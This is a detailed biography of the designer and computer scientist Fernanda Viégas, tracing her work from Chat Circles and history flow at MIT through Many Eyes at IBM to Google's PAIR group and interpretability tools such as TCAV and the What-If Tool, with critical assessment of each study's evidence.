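# Fernanda Viégas: a professional biography

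## From Brazil to MIT, and pictures of online conversation, to 2005

Fernanda Bertini Viégas (born 1971) is a Brazilian designer and computer scientist, a professor at Harvard University and a principal scientist at Google. She started out in information visualization, which turns data into pictures, often interactive ones, so that people can see patterns in it. She later applied those skills to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a machine-learning model when it produces an output. Interpretability researchers usually build for other experts, but Viégas wants to use their advances to give lay users more control over AI systems, according to *Fernanda Viégas*, her profile at the Kempner Institute, an AI institute at Harvard. One attempt at this is TalkTuner, a prototype dashboard from her lab that shows people what a chatbot has assumed about them. Most of what she built as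 a student, before she worked on AI, also gave people a picture of their own data.

Viégas grew up in Rio de Janeiro. In college she went through three majors in three years before settling on graphic design and art history, according to the profile *Fernanda Viégas puts people at the heart of AI* (2020). She earned a bachelor's degree in both subjects from the University of Kansas in 1997, then moved to the MIT Media Lab, where designers and engineers work side by side. There she earned a master's degree in 2000 and a doctorate in 2005, both in Media Arts and Sciences. Her supervisor was Judith Donath, whose Sociable Media Group studied how people interact online.

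Viégas discusses her move from design to computing, and sometimes being the only woman in the room, in a podcast episode, Audible's *An Unconventional Path to Computer Science* (2024). On her alumni page, MIT Media Lab's *Fernanda B. Viegas*, she credits the Lab with teaching her to think about research questions from several angles. Her doctoral thesis, *Revealing individual and collective pasts* (2005), lists who did what on her projects. For two of her three email projects, she designed and programmed the interface, while a computer scientist or a linguist wrote the software behind it. She made the third, Mountain, by herself; it shows a person's email contacts accumulating over the years. She also programmed two visualizations alone during an internship at Microsoft Research, so by the middle of her doctorate she could build a working system without a partner.

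### Chat Circles and the thesis

Viégas began Chat Circles as a project for Donath's class on virtual communities, and the two published it in 1999. Early chat rooms were columns of scrolling text. Later ones gave each user a figure to move around the screen, but its position usually didn't affect who could talk to whom. In Chat Circles, each participant is a coloured circle on a large flat space, and whatever they type appears inside it. Everyone has a "hearing range", so only people whose circles are near each other can communicate. People join a conversation by moving towards it and leave by moving away, much as at a party. Several conversations can therefore go on in one room without being mixed together in a single scroll of text.

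During her doctorate Viégas added traces. A moving circle now left a trail of dots that faded within seconds, and a message left a pale disc that took ten hours to fade, so a visitor to an empty room could see where people had been talking. She and fellow student Andrew Fiore tested the traces on 20 people in five groups of four, three groups with traces and two without. The people with traces spent 10.3 percent of their time moving, compared with 4.4 percent for the others, and kept their circles slightly closer together. One of them wrote "OK" with a trail of dots instead of typing it. The difference in movement is large and statistically significant (Viégas gives p < 0.001), but people in the same chat room react to each other, so the comparison is effectively between three rooms and two.

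In her thesis, Viégas asked whether visualizing the patterns in social archives helps people understand the online spaces they inhabit and the relationships they maintain there. Social archives are anything that online contact leaves behind, such as old emails, forum posts or edit histories. Viégas built her tools mainly for the people who had produced the data, while most other tools served analysts who were studying somebody else.

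Her two Microsoft projects were about Usenet, a worldwide network of discussion groups. One plotted everyone who had posted in a group in a given month, and the other laid out a single author's posts over a year. The people who tested the tools were heavy users who knew the posts were public, but several still gasped at how much they could tell about a stranger at a glance. One marvelled that they could see an author as a vegetarian Volvo driver with environmentalist sympathies, while others found that much insight dangerous. Viégas replied that the record exists anyway, and that an interface that makes it visible helps users because they can then adjust what they do.

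Themail, her most developed email project, shows a person's correspondence with one contact as columns of words, one column per month. Each word is sized by its frequency in that month's messages with the contact, multiplied by the inverse of its frequency in the rest of the archive. If the user often writes "environment" to one friend but rarely to anyone else, the word appears large in that friend's columns. Clicking a word brings up the emails that contain it.

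Sixteen people tried Themail on their own archives. Viégas had learned from an earlier project that most people would not hand their email over to a laboratory, so the participants ran the program on their own computers and she interviewed them afterwards. They mostly told stories. A graduate student whom the thesis calls Ann saw wedding words fill the columns for her husband, parents and bridesmaids, then disappear the month after. She also noticed that her grandmother's columns were unlike anyone else's and full of religious holidays. Another participant could not remember why "femur" had come up in emails with a parent, then clicked on the word and remembered that a grandmother had been hurt. The program also failed at times, sometimes treating an email signature as conversation or letting a single forwarded joke dominate a whole month.

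Participants rated their enjoyment at 3.9 out of 5 on average, and 87 percent said they would use Themail again if it were part of their email program. Viégas answers her research question with "most certainly yes", which seems too strong for the evidence. The participants came from universities and technology or telecommunications companies, their interviewer had designed the software, and nobody compared it with scrolling through old mail. She concedes that much of the effect she measured for the tools that dealt with public archives rests on novelty. The interviews support a narrower and, to my mind, more interesting conclusion, that people used a tool for data analysis roughly as they would use a photo album.

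She made one piece with no analytical purpose. *Artifacts of the Presence Era*, which ran at the Institute of Contemporary Art in Boston from January to April 2003, recorded a gallery with a camera and a microphone. Every five minutes it added a strip of video to a growing stack, and the strip was thicker if the room had been loud. It compressed and merged older strips under the new ones, like layers of rock, and visitors could turn a knob to look back through them.

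### History flow

Viégas was an intern at IBM when she began her long partnership with Martin Wattenberg, a visualization researcher there. Wattenberg recalls on his web page *History Flow* that it started in 2003, when the two decided to find out how people edit Wikipedia. According to her thesis, she worked at IBM Research under Wattenberg's guidance and outside Donath's supervision, and she and Wattenberg shared every part of the job, from the first ideas to implementation and testing. *Studying Cooperation and Conflict between Authors with history flow Visualizations*, the paper they presented with Kushal Dave in 2004, lists Viégas at the MIT Media Lab and both co-authors at IBM. Wattenberg also served as a reader of her thesis. She has advised later Media Lab students to intern if they can.

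Wikipedia was then two years old and had a little over 100,000 articles. Anyone could change any of them, and many people thought this was a hopeless way to make an encyclopedia. The site kept every past version of every page, so it held the evidence of how it worked, but in a form that nobody could read. The entry on Microsoft alone had 198 versions by August 2003, totaling 6.2 megabytes of text. Wikipedia's comparison tool showed only two versions at a time and could mark a two-page paragraph as deleted because of one comma.

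A history flow diagram shows which author's text survives from one version of a document to the next. Viégas and colleagues explain it with three imaginary authors, Mary, Suzanne and Andrew:

1. Mary writes a page. The diagram shows this first version as a vertical line, as long as the text is long, all in Mary's colour. The paper calls it a revision line.
2. Suzanne adds a passage at the end. A second line appears to the right of the first. It is longer, with Suzanne's colour at the bottom.
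3. Andrew cuts part of Mary's text and puts a short passage of his own between hers and Suzanne's. The third line has less of Mary's colour and a small piece of Andrew's.
4. Suzanne inserts something in the middle of what remains of Mary's text, so the fourth line shows Mary's colour in two pieces.

The lines alone don't make it easy to follow a passage, so the program draws a shaded band between each stretch of text and the same stretch in the next version. Text that survives forms a continuous stream from left to right, with gaps where somebody deleted or inserted something. The program matches whole sentences, so a sentence with one new comma counts as new, but this is still much finer than the paragraphs Wikipedia uses.

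The user can also choose how to space the lines. With equal spacing, every edit gets the same room, however briefly it lasted. With spacing by date, the distance between two lines is proportional to the time between the edits, so edits in quick succession almost merge. On the page about abortion, equal spacing shows black gashes where someone had deleted the article's text. The gashes disappear when the lines are spaced by date, because other editors repaired the page so quickly that the damage has no visible width.

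The team read more than 70 page histories this way and saw the same pattern on almost every vandalised page. They then looked for it in the whole database as of May 2003, which held 130,596 content pages with an average of 5.7 versions each. Since no program could recognise vandalism as such, they counted mass deletions and measured how long each resulting version stayed up.

| Kind of version | Number | Mean survival | Median survival |
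|---|---|---|---|
| All content | 618,502 | 22.3 days | 90.4 minutes |
| Mass deletions | 3,574 | 7.7 days | 2.8 minutes |
| Mass deletions with a particular obscenity | 47 | 1.8 days | 1.7 minutes |

Half of all mass deletions were repaired within 2.8 minutes, but the mean was 7.7 days, about 4,000 times as long. The two figures differ so much because a few very long-lasting deletions can dominate the mean while hardly moving the median. If 95 out of 100 deletions had been repaired instantly, the other five would have had to last an average of 154 days to produce that mean. So the usual summary, that Wikipedia repairs vandalism within minutes, is true of most mass deletions but badly wrong about a minority. That minority matters because readers' chance of landing on a wrecked page depends on the total time that pages stay wrecked and on how many people visit them, though the paper does not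 break survival down by traffic.

Some of that long tail probably isn't vandalism. The rule counted a version as a mass deletion if it was at least 90 percent smaller than the page's largest earlier version, did not redirect readers to another page, and did not come from an administrator. Viégas and her colleagues acknowledge that this caught many edits that looked well-intentioned on closer inspection. An editor who moved most of an overgrown entry elsewhere could meet the rule's criteria, and nobody would hurry to undo that edit. To address this problem, they used the 47 obscene deletions, all of which they judged malicious, and the mean drops to 1.8 days. But with only 47 cases, one page that nobody looked at for twelve weeks could account for nearly all of that mean.

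The rule also misses many kinds of vandalism. One user pasted the Windows 98 "readme" file into the article on chemistry, which made the page longer. Another redirected "Israel" to "feces", but redirects were exempt. The rule would also miss a plausible false date or an invented quotation, which readers are least likely to catch. The statistics therefore describe blatant damage, the easiest kind to notice and repair. Within that limit, the finding seems solid. According to Wattenberg's page, it was later replicated by his and Viégas's lab and by researchers at PARC, a research centre in California, though the page refers only to "certain types of vandalism".

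The team noticed other patterns first in the pictures. When versions of the page about chocolate are spaced equally, a sharp zigzag appears, the mark of what Wikipedians call an edit war. Two users disagreed over whether a kind of chocolate sculpture called "coulage" existed, and the paragraph about it was alternately removed and restored over 12 consecutive versions before it disappeared for good. Some edit wars lasted 20 versions. The team was surprised that edit wars were not confined to controversial subjects. They also found a good deal of negotiation. The short comments that editors attach to their changes often read like a conversation, with replies to objections that nobody had raised yet. When comments did not settle a matter, the argument moved to the article's "talk page". Talk pages accounted for 17 percent of all versions in the database.

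Anonymous users had contributed about 31 percent of versions, but their share differed widely from page to page, for no reason the team could find. They had written much of the entry on Microsoft and very little of the one on Brazil. Regular editors told the researchers that they watched unfamiliar names and addresses especially closely. Yet the team saw no clear connection between anonymity and vandalism. This was an impression from reading page histories, and the paper gives no vandalism rates for the two groups. Some vandals had registered, a few under deliberately offensive names, and one anonymous contributor edited the page on capitalism 55 times in seven months, making substantial additions that later editors kept.

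Articles didn't stabilize with age either. The 273 pages with more than 100 versions were, on average, still growing. Text by a page's first author tended to outlast later additions, perhaps because whoever starts a page sets its tone. Viégas and colleagues offered only hypotheses about why the site worked: watchlists, which notify editors when someone changes a page they care about; a separate place for arguments; and a shared commitment to a neutral point of view.

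Wattenberg describes the paper as the first computer science publication to analyse Wikipedia. Viégas submitted her thesis in August 2005 and, according to Edge, joined IBM's Visual Communication Lab that October. She and Wattenberg later created Many Eyes there, a public website for charting data.

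## IBM, Many Eyes and Flowing Media, 2005 to 2010

At IBM, Viégas and Wattenberg led the Visual Communication Lab in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Wattenberg had founded it in 2005, according to the biographies in Interalia Magazine's *Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg*. Their best-known project there was the Many Eyes website, where anyone could upload data, chart it and discuss the result. Wattenberg recalls on his web page *Many Eyes* that the idea came from earlier visualizations with an unexpectedly strong social side. His NameVoyager, which plotted the popularity of baby names, and her PostHistory, which displayed a person's email history, both got people talking to one another.

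In a March 2007 article quoted by Jacobs (2007), Viégas and Wattenberg described their agenda as "to scale the audience, not the data." Visualization researchers usually used "scaling" to mean drawing bigger data sets. In *Many Eyes*, Viégas, Wattenberg and colleagues (2007) asked what would happen if the audience grew instead, and they saw two obstacles. Only specialists could make an interactive chart and publish it on the web, so a blogger with an interesting table had to settle for a static picture. Readers who noticed something in an online chart also had no easy way to point it out to others.

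The site opened on 23 January 2007 and was free to use. Matt McKeon, a developer in the lab, described it in eWeek's *IBM Uses Many Eyes to Visualize Data* as a project to "figure out ways for people to build communities around data". The start-up Swivel, which called itself "YouTube for data", had opened a similar site the month before. The visualization researcher Robert Kosara complained in EagerEyes' *Swivel vs. Many Eyes* that Swivel's makers seemed unaware of the research in his field. Swivel offered static business charts, while Many Eyes let readers filter a chart, zoom in or switch to another column of the data.

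### From a table to a chart

Many visitors arrived through links on blogs, with no training and no particular reason to stay. The team wanted them to understand the site immediately, which ruled out more powerful ways of storing data. When the team asked a professor who taught introductory statistics whether the site should accept files in XML, a common data format, she replied, "What's XML?" They settled on a plain table that people could copy from a spreadsheet and paste into a box. The program guessed whether each column held text or numbers, allowing for currency symbols and European punctuation, and users could correct the guess. The site also accepted ordinary prose, for charts based on word counts.

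Each type of chart came with a set of slots, and each slot accepted only certain columns. Some took a single text column or a single numeric column, while others took every column of the right type. To make a chart, the user matched the columns of a table to the slots of a chart type. The paper mentions basketball salaries as an example. Suppose a user pastes in this invented table, with salaries in millions of dollars:

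| Player | Position | 2006 salary | 2007 salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | Guard | 2 | 4 |
| Baker | Guard | 6 | 8 |
| Cole | Center | 9 | 9 |

1. **Bar chart.** The label slot takes one text column, so the user picks either player or position. The value slot takes any number of numeric columns, so the program fills it with both years' salaries. If the label is the player, each player gets a bar for each year. If it is the position, the program has to combine the two guards. Averaging them gives 6 for guards in 2007, against 9 for the center.
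2. **Pie chart.** The label slot works the same way, but the value slot takes only one numeric column, so the user has to pick a year. With position and 2007, the program adds the guards' salaries together. They get a slice of 12 and the center gets a slice of 9.

The center ranks first in the bar chart and the guards rank first in the pie chart, though both charts use the same column of numbers. In early trials, people usually expected bar charts to show averages (though sometimes totals), always expected pie charts to show totals, and didn't want scatterplots to combine values. Viégas and colleagues therefore gave each chart type its own default, which users could change. Most data tools made people reshape their tables before drawing a chart. Many Eyes let them reshape the data while looking at the chart, so they could see the effect of each choice.

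Nobody, including the uploader, could edit a data set once it was on Many Eyes. If someone changed a number, the charts built on it would no longer match the data, and comments might discuss a spike that had disappeared. The team found this a hard decision. Users kept asking to edit, and some uploaded successive corrected versions of the same file. They could delete their own data only if nobody had charted it yet. The Open Knowledge Foundation's *Storing and visualizing open data II* (2007) criticized Many Eyes and Swivel for their closed code, their lack of explicit licences and their failure to keep versions of data sets. Keeping versions would have eased the problem, since an old comment could have stayed with the old table.

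An interactive chart can have hundreds of possible views, so users could attach a snapshot to a comment to show which view they meant. The snapshot stored the current filters, zoom and choice of columns at its own web address. A small picture of the view appeared beside the comment, and clicking on it restored the live chart to that state. The commenter could also highlight particular bars or dots. Xconomy's *Numbers Game* gives an example from a chart of US federal spending from 1962 to 2004. One visitor isolated a huge spike in "deposit insurance" between 1987 and 1992, saved the view and asked what had caused it. Within days another visitor suggested the savings and loan bailout.

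### What people did with it

In its first two months Many Eyes had about 100,000 user sessions. People uploaded roughly 2,100 data sets, made 1,700 visualizations and left about 450 comments. The registered users took part to very different degrees:

| | People | Share of registered users |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | 1,463 | 100% |
| Uploaded data | 625 | 43% |
| Made a visualization | 425 | 29% |
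| Left a comment | 113 | 8% |

The team said it wanted to "democratize" visualization, by which it meant both getting the technology to the broadest possible audience and encouraging a democratic, deliberative style of data analysis. The early figures suggest more progress on the first aim than on the second. More than 400 people made interactive charts in a browser without writing code, and the four most popular types were bubble charts, network diagrams, tag clouds and treemaps. But the paper doesn't report how many of these people could already have made such charts some other way. It says users ranged from scientists and middle managers to sports fans and "self-proclaimed data geeks", but gives no numbers for each group.

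Users left about one comment for every 220 sessions. Around 90 percent of comments were on charts rather than data sets, which Viégas and colleagues took as a possible sign that visualizations start conversations. Charts may also have drawn more comments because more people saw them, since outside links often led straight to them.

Much of the conversation about Many Eyes charts took place on other sites and was not counted in the site's own figures. In *Harry Potter and the Meat-Filled Freezer*, Viégas, Wattenberg and colleagues (2008) tracked charts to the blogs that discussed them. Two days after the launch, a user uploaded a list of names that occur together in verses of the Bible and drew them as a network. The user's blog post about it attracted more than a hundred comments and references, and over 200 links from other sites. The researchers were surprised that the most linked chart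 on Many Eyes, which had Jesus as the biggest dot, in the middle, contained nothing new to a knowledgeable Christian. They suggested that a fact may not have to be new to be worth sharing.

Their title comes from two other charts, a tag cloud of the meat in somebody's freezer and a chart of the fifty most popular books on a cataloguing site. After one of the researchers highlighted the books he had read, 14 users turned the book chart into a game. Other people charted their weight during a diet or the countries they had visited. Some users did serious analysis. A doctoral student in linguistics uploaded 43 data sets for his thesis, and a chart of official US birth statistics exposed an obvious error, since it implied that women in their fifties had nine twins on average. These cases are good evidence of how varied the uses were, but not of how common each use was, because the researchers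 chose them for their themes. Danis, Viégas and colleagues (2008) interviewed users for *Your place or mine* and likewise found that much of the collaboration took place off the site.

Wattenberg acknowledged this in the Xconomy interview. The lab had expected to create a conversation on Many Eyes itself, but was now content for the site to be part of a larger one. By then, users had uploaded more than 8,700 data sets. Wattenberg agreed that people often chose the wrong type of chart for their data, but he expected them to learn. He compared the problem to the early days of desktop publishing, when people put twelve fonts in one document because they could.

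Three years later, VizWiz's *Many Eyes hurts my eyes* (2010) called the goal of democratizing visualization "fantastic" but criticized many of the charts as badly made, including a pie chart with far too many slices that should have been a bar chart. The slots could keep a column of names off a numeric axis, but they didn't limit the number of slices in a pie chart.

*Public Data and Visualizations* (Morton, Balazinska and colleagues, 2014), a study from outside the lab, examined how people used Many Eyes and Tableau Public, a free service from the software company Tableau. According to Morton's summary in *Interactive Data Integration and Entity Resolution for Exploratory Visual Data Analytics* (2015), both services were attracting hundreds or thousands of new accounts a month, but most users made one visualization and never came back. Morton partly blames the tools for assuming clean, well-structured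 data, when preparing the data is often most of the work. A single visit isn't necessarily a failure, since someone who needs one chart for a blog post has no reason to return, but the result does count against the hope that a lasting community of analysts would form around Many Eyes.

### Closure and award

IBM closed Many Eyes in June 2015. Darrow (2015), in *IBM is shutting Many Eyes data visualization service*, reported that the reason was unclear and that *Fortune* could not reach the company for comment. According to Darrow, the site had already gone offline in 2009 when its first funding ended, and IBM's Business Analytics group revived it in 2013. The 2009 date is doubtful, since VizWiz was reviewing the site's chart options in October 2010. Many Eyes outlasted Swivel, an early rival that closed in the summer of 2010, by about five years.

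Two years after the closure, the 2007 paper won a ten-year Test of Time Award from IEEE VIS, a visualization conference. The committee, which was unanimous, gave its reasons in IEEE VIS's *Test of Time Awards* (2017). It counted 671 citations, but put more weight on the paper's influence on three groups:

- **Researchers** began to think about the general public as users, and not only experts in a subject. The committee credited the paper with drawing attention to personal data, collaboration and the web.
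- **Companies** now offered public tools of their own, such as Tableau Public and Microsoft's Power BI.
- **The general public** had gained the most, in the committee's view, through the idea of democratizing data and visualization.

The committee offered no evidence that Many Eyes led to the commercial tools, and the example of Swivel suggests that others already had the idea by 2006. On her MIT Media Lab page, Viégas claims more narrowly that Many Eyes was the first system to let non-experts upload data and create "cutting-edge interactive visualizations" online without coding. The 2007 paper's comparison supports this, as the other public sites it discusses had only standard static charts.

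### Artworks, a studio and Google

While at IBM, Viégas and Wattenberg also made art together. In 2008 they began Fleshmap, a series about sensuality and the body that included web pieces, videos and installations. Their interactive piece Web Seer visualized the completions that Google Suggest proposed for half-typed searches, so that people could compare what others were asking about two subjects. It was online by 8 January 2010, when Slaw's *The Friday Fillip* (2010) recommended it as a way of comparing what millions of people think, although people don't necessarily believe what they type into a search box. Web Seer predates Flowing Media, though Tang (2010), in *Rather amusing search tool demonstrated at the LITA National Forum*, later called it a product of that company.

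Viégas and Wattenberg left IBM to start Flowing Media, a visualization studio in Cambridge, and announced it on 8 April 2010. Tunkelang (2010), in *Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg Start a New Company*, quotes their message asking for introductions to anyone with "interesting data" who wanted "help bringing it to life". FlowingData's *Viegas/Wattenberg announce visualization startup* (2010) described the business as a consultancy for consumers and mass audiences, whom they had also tried to reach with Many Eyes. They visited a group of student programmers in New York in June, and hackNY (2010) noted that the company still consisted of the two of them.

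They were independent for less than four months. On 5 August they announced their move to Google in a blog post titled "That was fast!" FlowingData's *Martin Wattenberg talks data and visualization* (2010) reported the move six days later.

Accounts differ on whether Google bought the studio or only hired its founders. According to Viégas's MIT Media Lab page, "they were acquired by Google" three months after the start-up began. The wording seems to be her own, since the same paragraph refers to "our Many Eyes system". But in a description of their work reproduced in Bayou Renaissance Man's *Knowing which way the wind blows* (2012), the founders write only that they started Flowing Media "before joining Google", and their biographies in Interalia Magazine use the same words. None of these accounts mentions a price or what became of the company. Both founders had moved to Google by August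 2010, and because they were the studio's only staff, outsiders would have had difficulty telling an acquisition from a hiring.

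## Google, the wind map and PAIR, 2010 to 2021

At Google, Viégas and Wattenberg led Big Picture, a visualization research group in the company's Cambridge office. In its early years the group mostly visualized data for the general public, as the two had done at IBM, but now using Google's data. Google+ Ripples showed how a post spread through the company's social network, with circles for the people who shared it. Unfiltered.News, which Wattenberg describes on his page *Live Visualizations at Google*, showed which subjects the press in each country covered disproportionately. It also showed readers the news that their own country's press mostly missed.

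*Big Pictures with Big Messages* (Johnson, 2012) summarizes a talk in which the two gave their rules of design. They advised against "dumbing down" data, since people enjoy detail if the designer handles it well. They also thought people like to find their own world in a picture, and called this the "I can see my house from here" feature. Themail had relied on this too, by showing people their own email.

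### The wind map

Viégas and Wattenberg made the wind map as a personal art project and released it in 2012. It shows the wind over the United States as pale, moving streaks on a dark map. The data come from the National Digital Forecast Database, where the US National Weather Service publishes near-term forecasts and revises them every hour.

A wind forecast gives a direction and a speed for each place. Many weather maps put a small arrow at each point, but the wind map uses moving streaks. Each streak follows the forecast direction at its current position, moves faster where the wind is stronger, and leaves a fading trail. Faster streaks leave longer trails, so windy regions stand out. The trails move constantly, but the forecast changes only once an hour, so the motion illustrates the wind's speed and direction and doesn't track actual gusts.

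Professional meteorologists started using the map after it went online. In *Trailblazing visualization experts to join Harvard faculty*, an announcement from Harvard's engineering school, Viégas recalls one who had looked at this kind of data every day for 25 years. He told her the map had helped him better understand some differences in wind patterns, because he could see the details and the main trends together. "That's what I want to do," she adds. She doesn't say which patterns he meant. Sailors, surfers and firefighters also took an interest, according to Johnson, and some conspiracy theorists used the map to track mysterious chemicals in the air.

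The Museum of Modern Art in New York (MoMA) has the map in its permanent collection. MoMA's *Fernanda Bertini Viégas, Martin Wattenberg. Wind Map* records it as a gift of the designers, and Harvard SEAS says it was the first website the museum acquired. The map appeared in MoMA's *Applied Design* in 2013 and in three later exhibitions there, most recently "Pirouette: Turning Points in Design", which ran from 26 January to 15 November 2025. MoMA's *Pirouette Viewing Checklist* (2024) also lists two history flow prints, of the Wikipedia pages on abortion and chocolate.

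### From public data to machine learning

Google's *Big Picture Group* lists the group's projects, which range from maps of YouTube trends to tools for machine learning, where programs learn from examples. The group's work shifted toward machine learning around 2015. Viégas, with many others, wrote the paper that introduced TensorFlow, Google's open-source platform for machine learning, and in April 2016 she and Wattenberg gave a keynote called "Seeing Machines Think". Their group also helped make TensorFlow Playground, a small neural network that anyone can adjust in a web browser. A neural network learns by tuning many internal numbers, and even its makers can't easily tell from those numbers how it reaches an answer.

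Viégas has explained her interest mainly in terms of what the technology could do for people. She told Harvard SEAS that it could bring very large benefits, but only "if we design in a very participatory, inclusive way". In a talk abstract published by the software company Posit, she and Wattenberg list technical questions, such as how to debug a network and understand what is going on inside it, but say that perhaps the most important question is how to design systems that serve people best.

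These concerns led to PAIR, or People + AI Research, which the two announced on 10 July 2017. In *PAIR*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2017) said the initiative would "study and redesign the ways people interact with AI systems". They planned to work for engineers, for professionals such as doctors and farmers, and for everyday users. For everyday users, they asked whether they could "democratize the technology behind AI". They had also used the word "democratize" for Many Eyes.

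PAIR's first release was Facets, two visualizations that let engineers inspect a model's training data. Wattenberg and Viégas argued that machine-learning engineers have to debug their data as well as their code. Big Picture later became part of PAIR. PAIR's other work includes a guidebook, interactive essays called Explorables, and model cards, a form of documentation for models that the team developed with Google Cloud (Dixon and Terry, *Responsible AI at Google Research*, 2023).

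### The TensorFlow graph visualizer

A neural network processes an input in a series of layers. Each layer computes new numbers, called activations, from the previous layer's numbers. The TensorFlow graph visualizer shows the operations that produce the activations.

TensorFlow represents a model as a graph, with operations as nodes and the data passing between them as lines. A very simple model needs only a few nodes, for instance to multiply the input by a set of weights and add a constant. A large network has thousands, and some connect to so many others that ordinary layout software draws a tangle. Wongsuphasawat, Smilkov and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Dataflow Graphs of Deep Learning Models in TensorFlow*, describe how they made such graphs legible:

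1. The program groups operations into boxes, following the hierarchy of names in the developer's code. The user sees a few large boxes first and opens the ones of interest.
2. It takes less important nodes out of the main diagram, so their many connections no longer clutter it.
3. It bundles lines together, which keeps the layout stable when a box opens.

The program also highlights repeated structures. The overview depends on names the developer chose, so badly organized code will probably give a less useful diagram. The visualizer shows only which calculations a network performs, not why it gave a particular answer.

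Google shipped it as part of TensorBoard, TensorFlow's standard dashboard. The paper won the 2017 best paper award at VAST, a conference on visual analytics (IEEE VIS, *Best Paper Awards*). Its first author, Kanit Wongsuphasawat, did the work as a Google intern. Developers of later tools have complained that TensorBoard's diagrams still become cluttered and slow for very large networks.

### Testing with Concept Activation Vectors

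People think in concepts such as stripes, while an image classifier works with pixels and activations. Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV, measures how much a concept that the user chooses matters to a model's output. Viégas was one of seven authors of the paper, which appeared online in November 2017 and at a conference in 2018. In it, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, use the example of whether stripes matter when a network recognises a zebra:

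1. **Collect examples.** The user gathers pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. For some concepts, 30 pictures were enough.
2. **Record activations.** The network processes both sets, and the program saves the activations from one layer. If the layer has 1,000 activations, each picture becomes a point in a space with 1,000 dimensions.
3. **Train a linear classifier.** This finds a flat boundary with the striped pictures mostly on one side and the random ones mostly on the other.
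4. **Take its direction.** The arrow at right angles to the boundary, pointing to the striped side, is the concept activation vector.
5. **Test the zebra photos.** For each one, the program calculates whether a tiny step along the arrow would raise the network's zebra score. The TCAV score is the fraction of photos for which it would.

In symbols, the effect of the step on a photo *x* is *S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*. Here *f*(*x*) is the photo's activations, *h* is the zebra score as calculated from them, and *v* is the concept's arrow. The gradient ∇*h* shows how fast the score changes with each activation. Suppose a layer has only two activations and the arrow for stripes is (0.8, 0.6). With four invented zebra photos, the calculation looks like this:

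| Photo | Gradient | Effect of a step towards stripes | Score rises? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, −1) | 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0 | Yes |
| B | (−1, 1) | −0.8 + 0.6 = −0.2 | No |
| C | (1, 0.5) | 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 | Yes |
| D | (0.01, 0.02) | 0.008 + 0.012 = 0.02 | Yes |

The score rises for three of the four photos, so the TCAV score is 0.75. Photo D counts as much as photo C, although stripes hardly affect photo D's score.

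Even a meaningless set of pictures produces an arrow. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random pictures each time. They kept a concept only if its scores differed significantly from 0.5. In two widely used image classifiers, they found that red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras. The concept "female" was also highly relevant to the class "apron", though nobody had trained the network to recognise gender.

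To check the method against a known answer, the team trained four networks on photos of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word printed on each photo. The word always matched the photo in one training set and was less reliable in the others. They then tested the networks on photos without words. A network that still did well must have relied on the picture. All four networks had relied more on the picture than on the word for cabs, but this varied by network for cucumbers. The TCAV scores closely matched both results.

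The team then showed 50 people saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a model's output, for two of the networks. The participants rated how important the picture and the word were to the model. Their ratings were right only 52 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent, and they were very confident roughly as often when wrong as when right. This is good evidence against relying on those maps, but it doesn't show that people understand TCAV better, because the researchers compared the TCAV scores with the known answer themselves and never asked the participants to interpret them.

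The main later criticism is that a score can reflect the wrong concept. In *Explaining Explainability* (2024), Nicolson, Schut and colleagues trained a model on artificial images in which triangles were the only red shapes. Red got a high TCAV score for the label "striped triangles", although colour had nothing to do with that label. The model was unlikely to be relying on red, because it had classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set correctly. Red scored high because its arrow pointed partly towards triangles.

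Kim and colleagues had noticed that related concepts, such as brown and black hair, produce similar arrows, and offered a version of TCAV that compares two concepts directly. Nicolson and colleagues don't think researchers should give up the method either. They recommend testing several layers and checking how the arrows for related concepts overlap. Both remedies require the user to think of the confusing concept first. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, including Been Kim, the first author of the TCAV paper, found that concept-based tests did poorly when the user didn't know which misleading cue to look for. TCAV therefore seems better suited to testing for a suspected problem than to finding an unsuspected one.

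Researchers are still repairing TCAV. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) call the yes-or-no count a "fundamental flaw" because it makes scores unstable. In the invented example, a slight change in the arrow could turn photo D from a yes into a no and lower the score from 0.75 to 0.5. Schnoor and colleagues replace the count with a smooth function, so a small change in the arrow has only a small effect on the score.

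### The What-If Tool

The What-If Tool, which Google launched on 11 September 2018, needs only a model's inputs and outputs, whereas TCAV needs access to its activations. In *The What-If Tool*, Wexler (2018) explains that people usually had to write new code each time they wanted to see how a model would respond to a changed input. With the tool, they could edit the input on screen and run the model again.

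*The What-If Tool*, a 2019 paper that Viégas co-wrote with Wexler, Pushkarna and others, demonstrates this with census data and a neural network that predicts whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year. The network gave one person a score of 0.336 for high income. When the user changed the person's capital gains from $3,411 to $20,000, the score rose to 0.991.

The tool can also find the most similar person who got the opposite prediction. In this case that person was slightly younger, worked longer hours and had no capital gains, which seemed to contradict the first result. A chart of the score against capital gains showed why. The network associated small gains with low income and large gains with high income, but having no gains, as was the case for 90 percent of people, didn't lower the score the way small gains did.

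Users can also compare groups, such as men and women, or combinations of sex and race. The network predicted high income for men much more often than for women, and the census data contained the same disparity. The user can then choose a definition of fairness, which can change who gets a loan, for example. The tool adjusts the score that each group needs for a positive prediction to fit that definition. Under "demographic parity", similar shares of each group must get a positive prediction, so the tool raised the required score for men and lowered it for women. Other options aim for equal accuracy or require the same score for everyone.

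The paper's case studies show that people could use the tool to find real errors. One researcher at a large technology company saw that the chart for an important feature was flat for every example, meaning that changing the feature made no difference. A bug had kept the feature from reaching the model in use and had gone unnoticed for some time.

The team had less success reaching the public. They first had data journalists, activists and civil society groups in mind, but users needed a trained model and a data set, so the team settled for people with some machine learning experience. Many Eyes users had needed only a table, which they could paste from a spreadsheet.

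Google PAIR's *Tools & Platforms* still listed both TCAV and the What-If Tool in January 2026, but development of the What-If Tool seems to have slowed or stopped. As of May 2025, its code had last changed in September 2024, according to repository data from ecosyste.ms. PAIR's Learning Interpretability Tool now has some of the same functions. Dixon and Terry reported in 2023 that it had gained support for images and tables and a "Dive" view for exploring data.

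### The SIGCHI Academy

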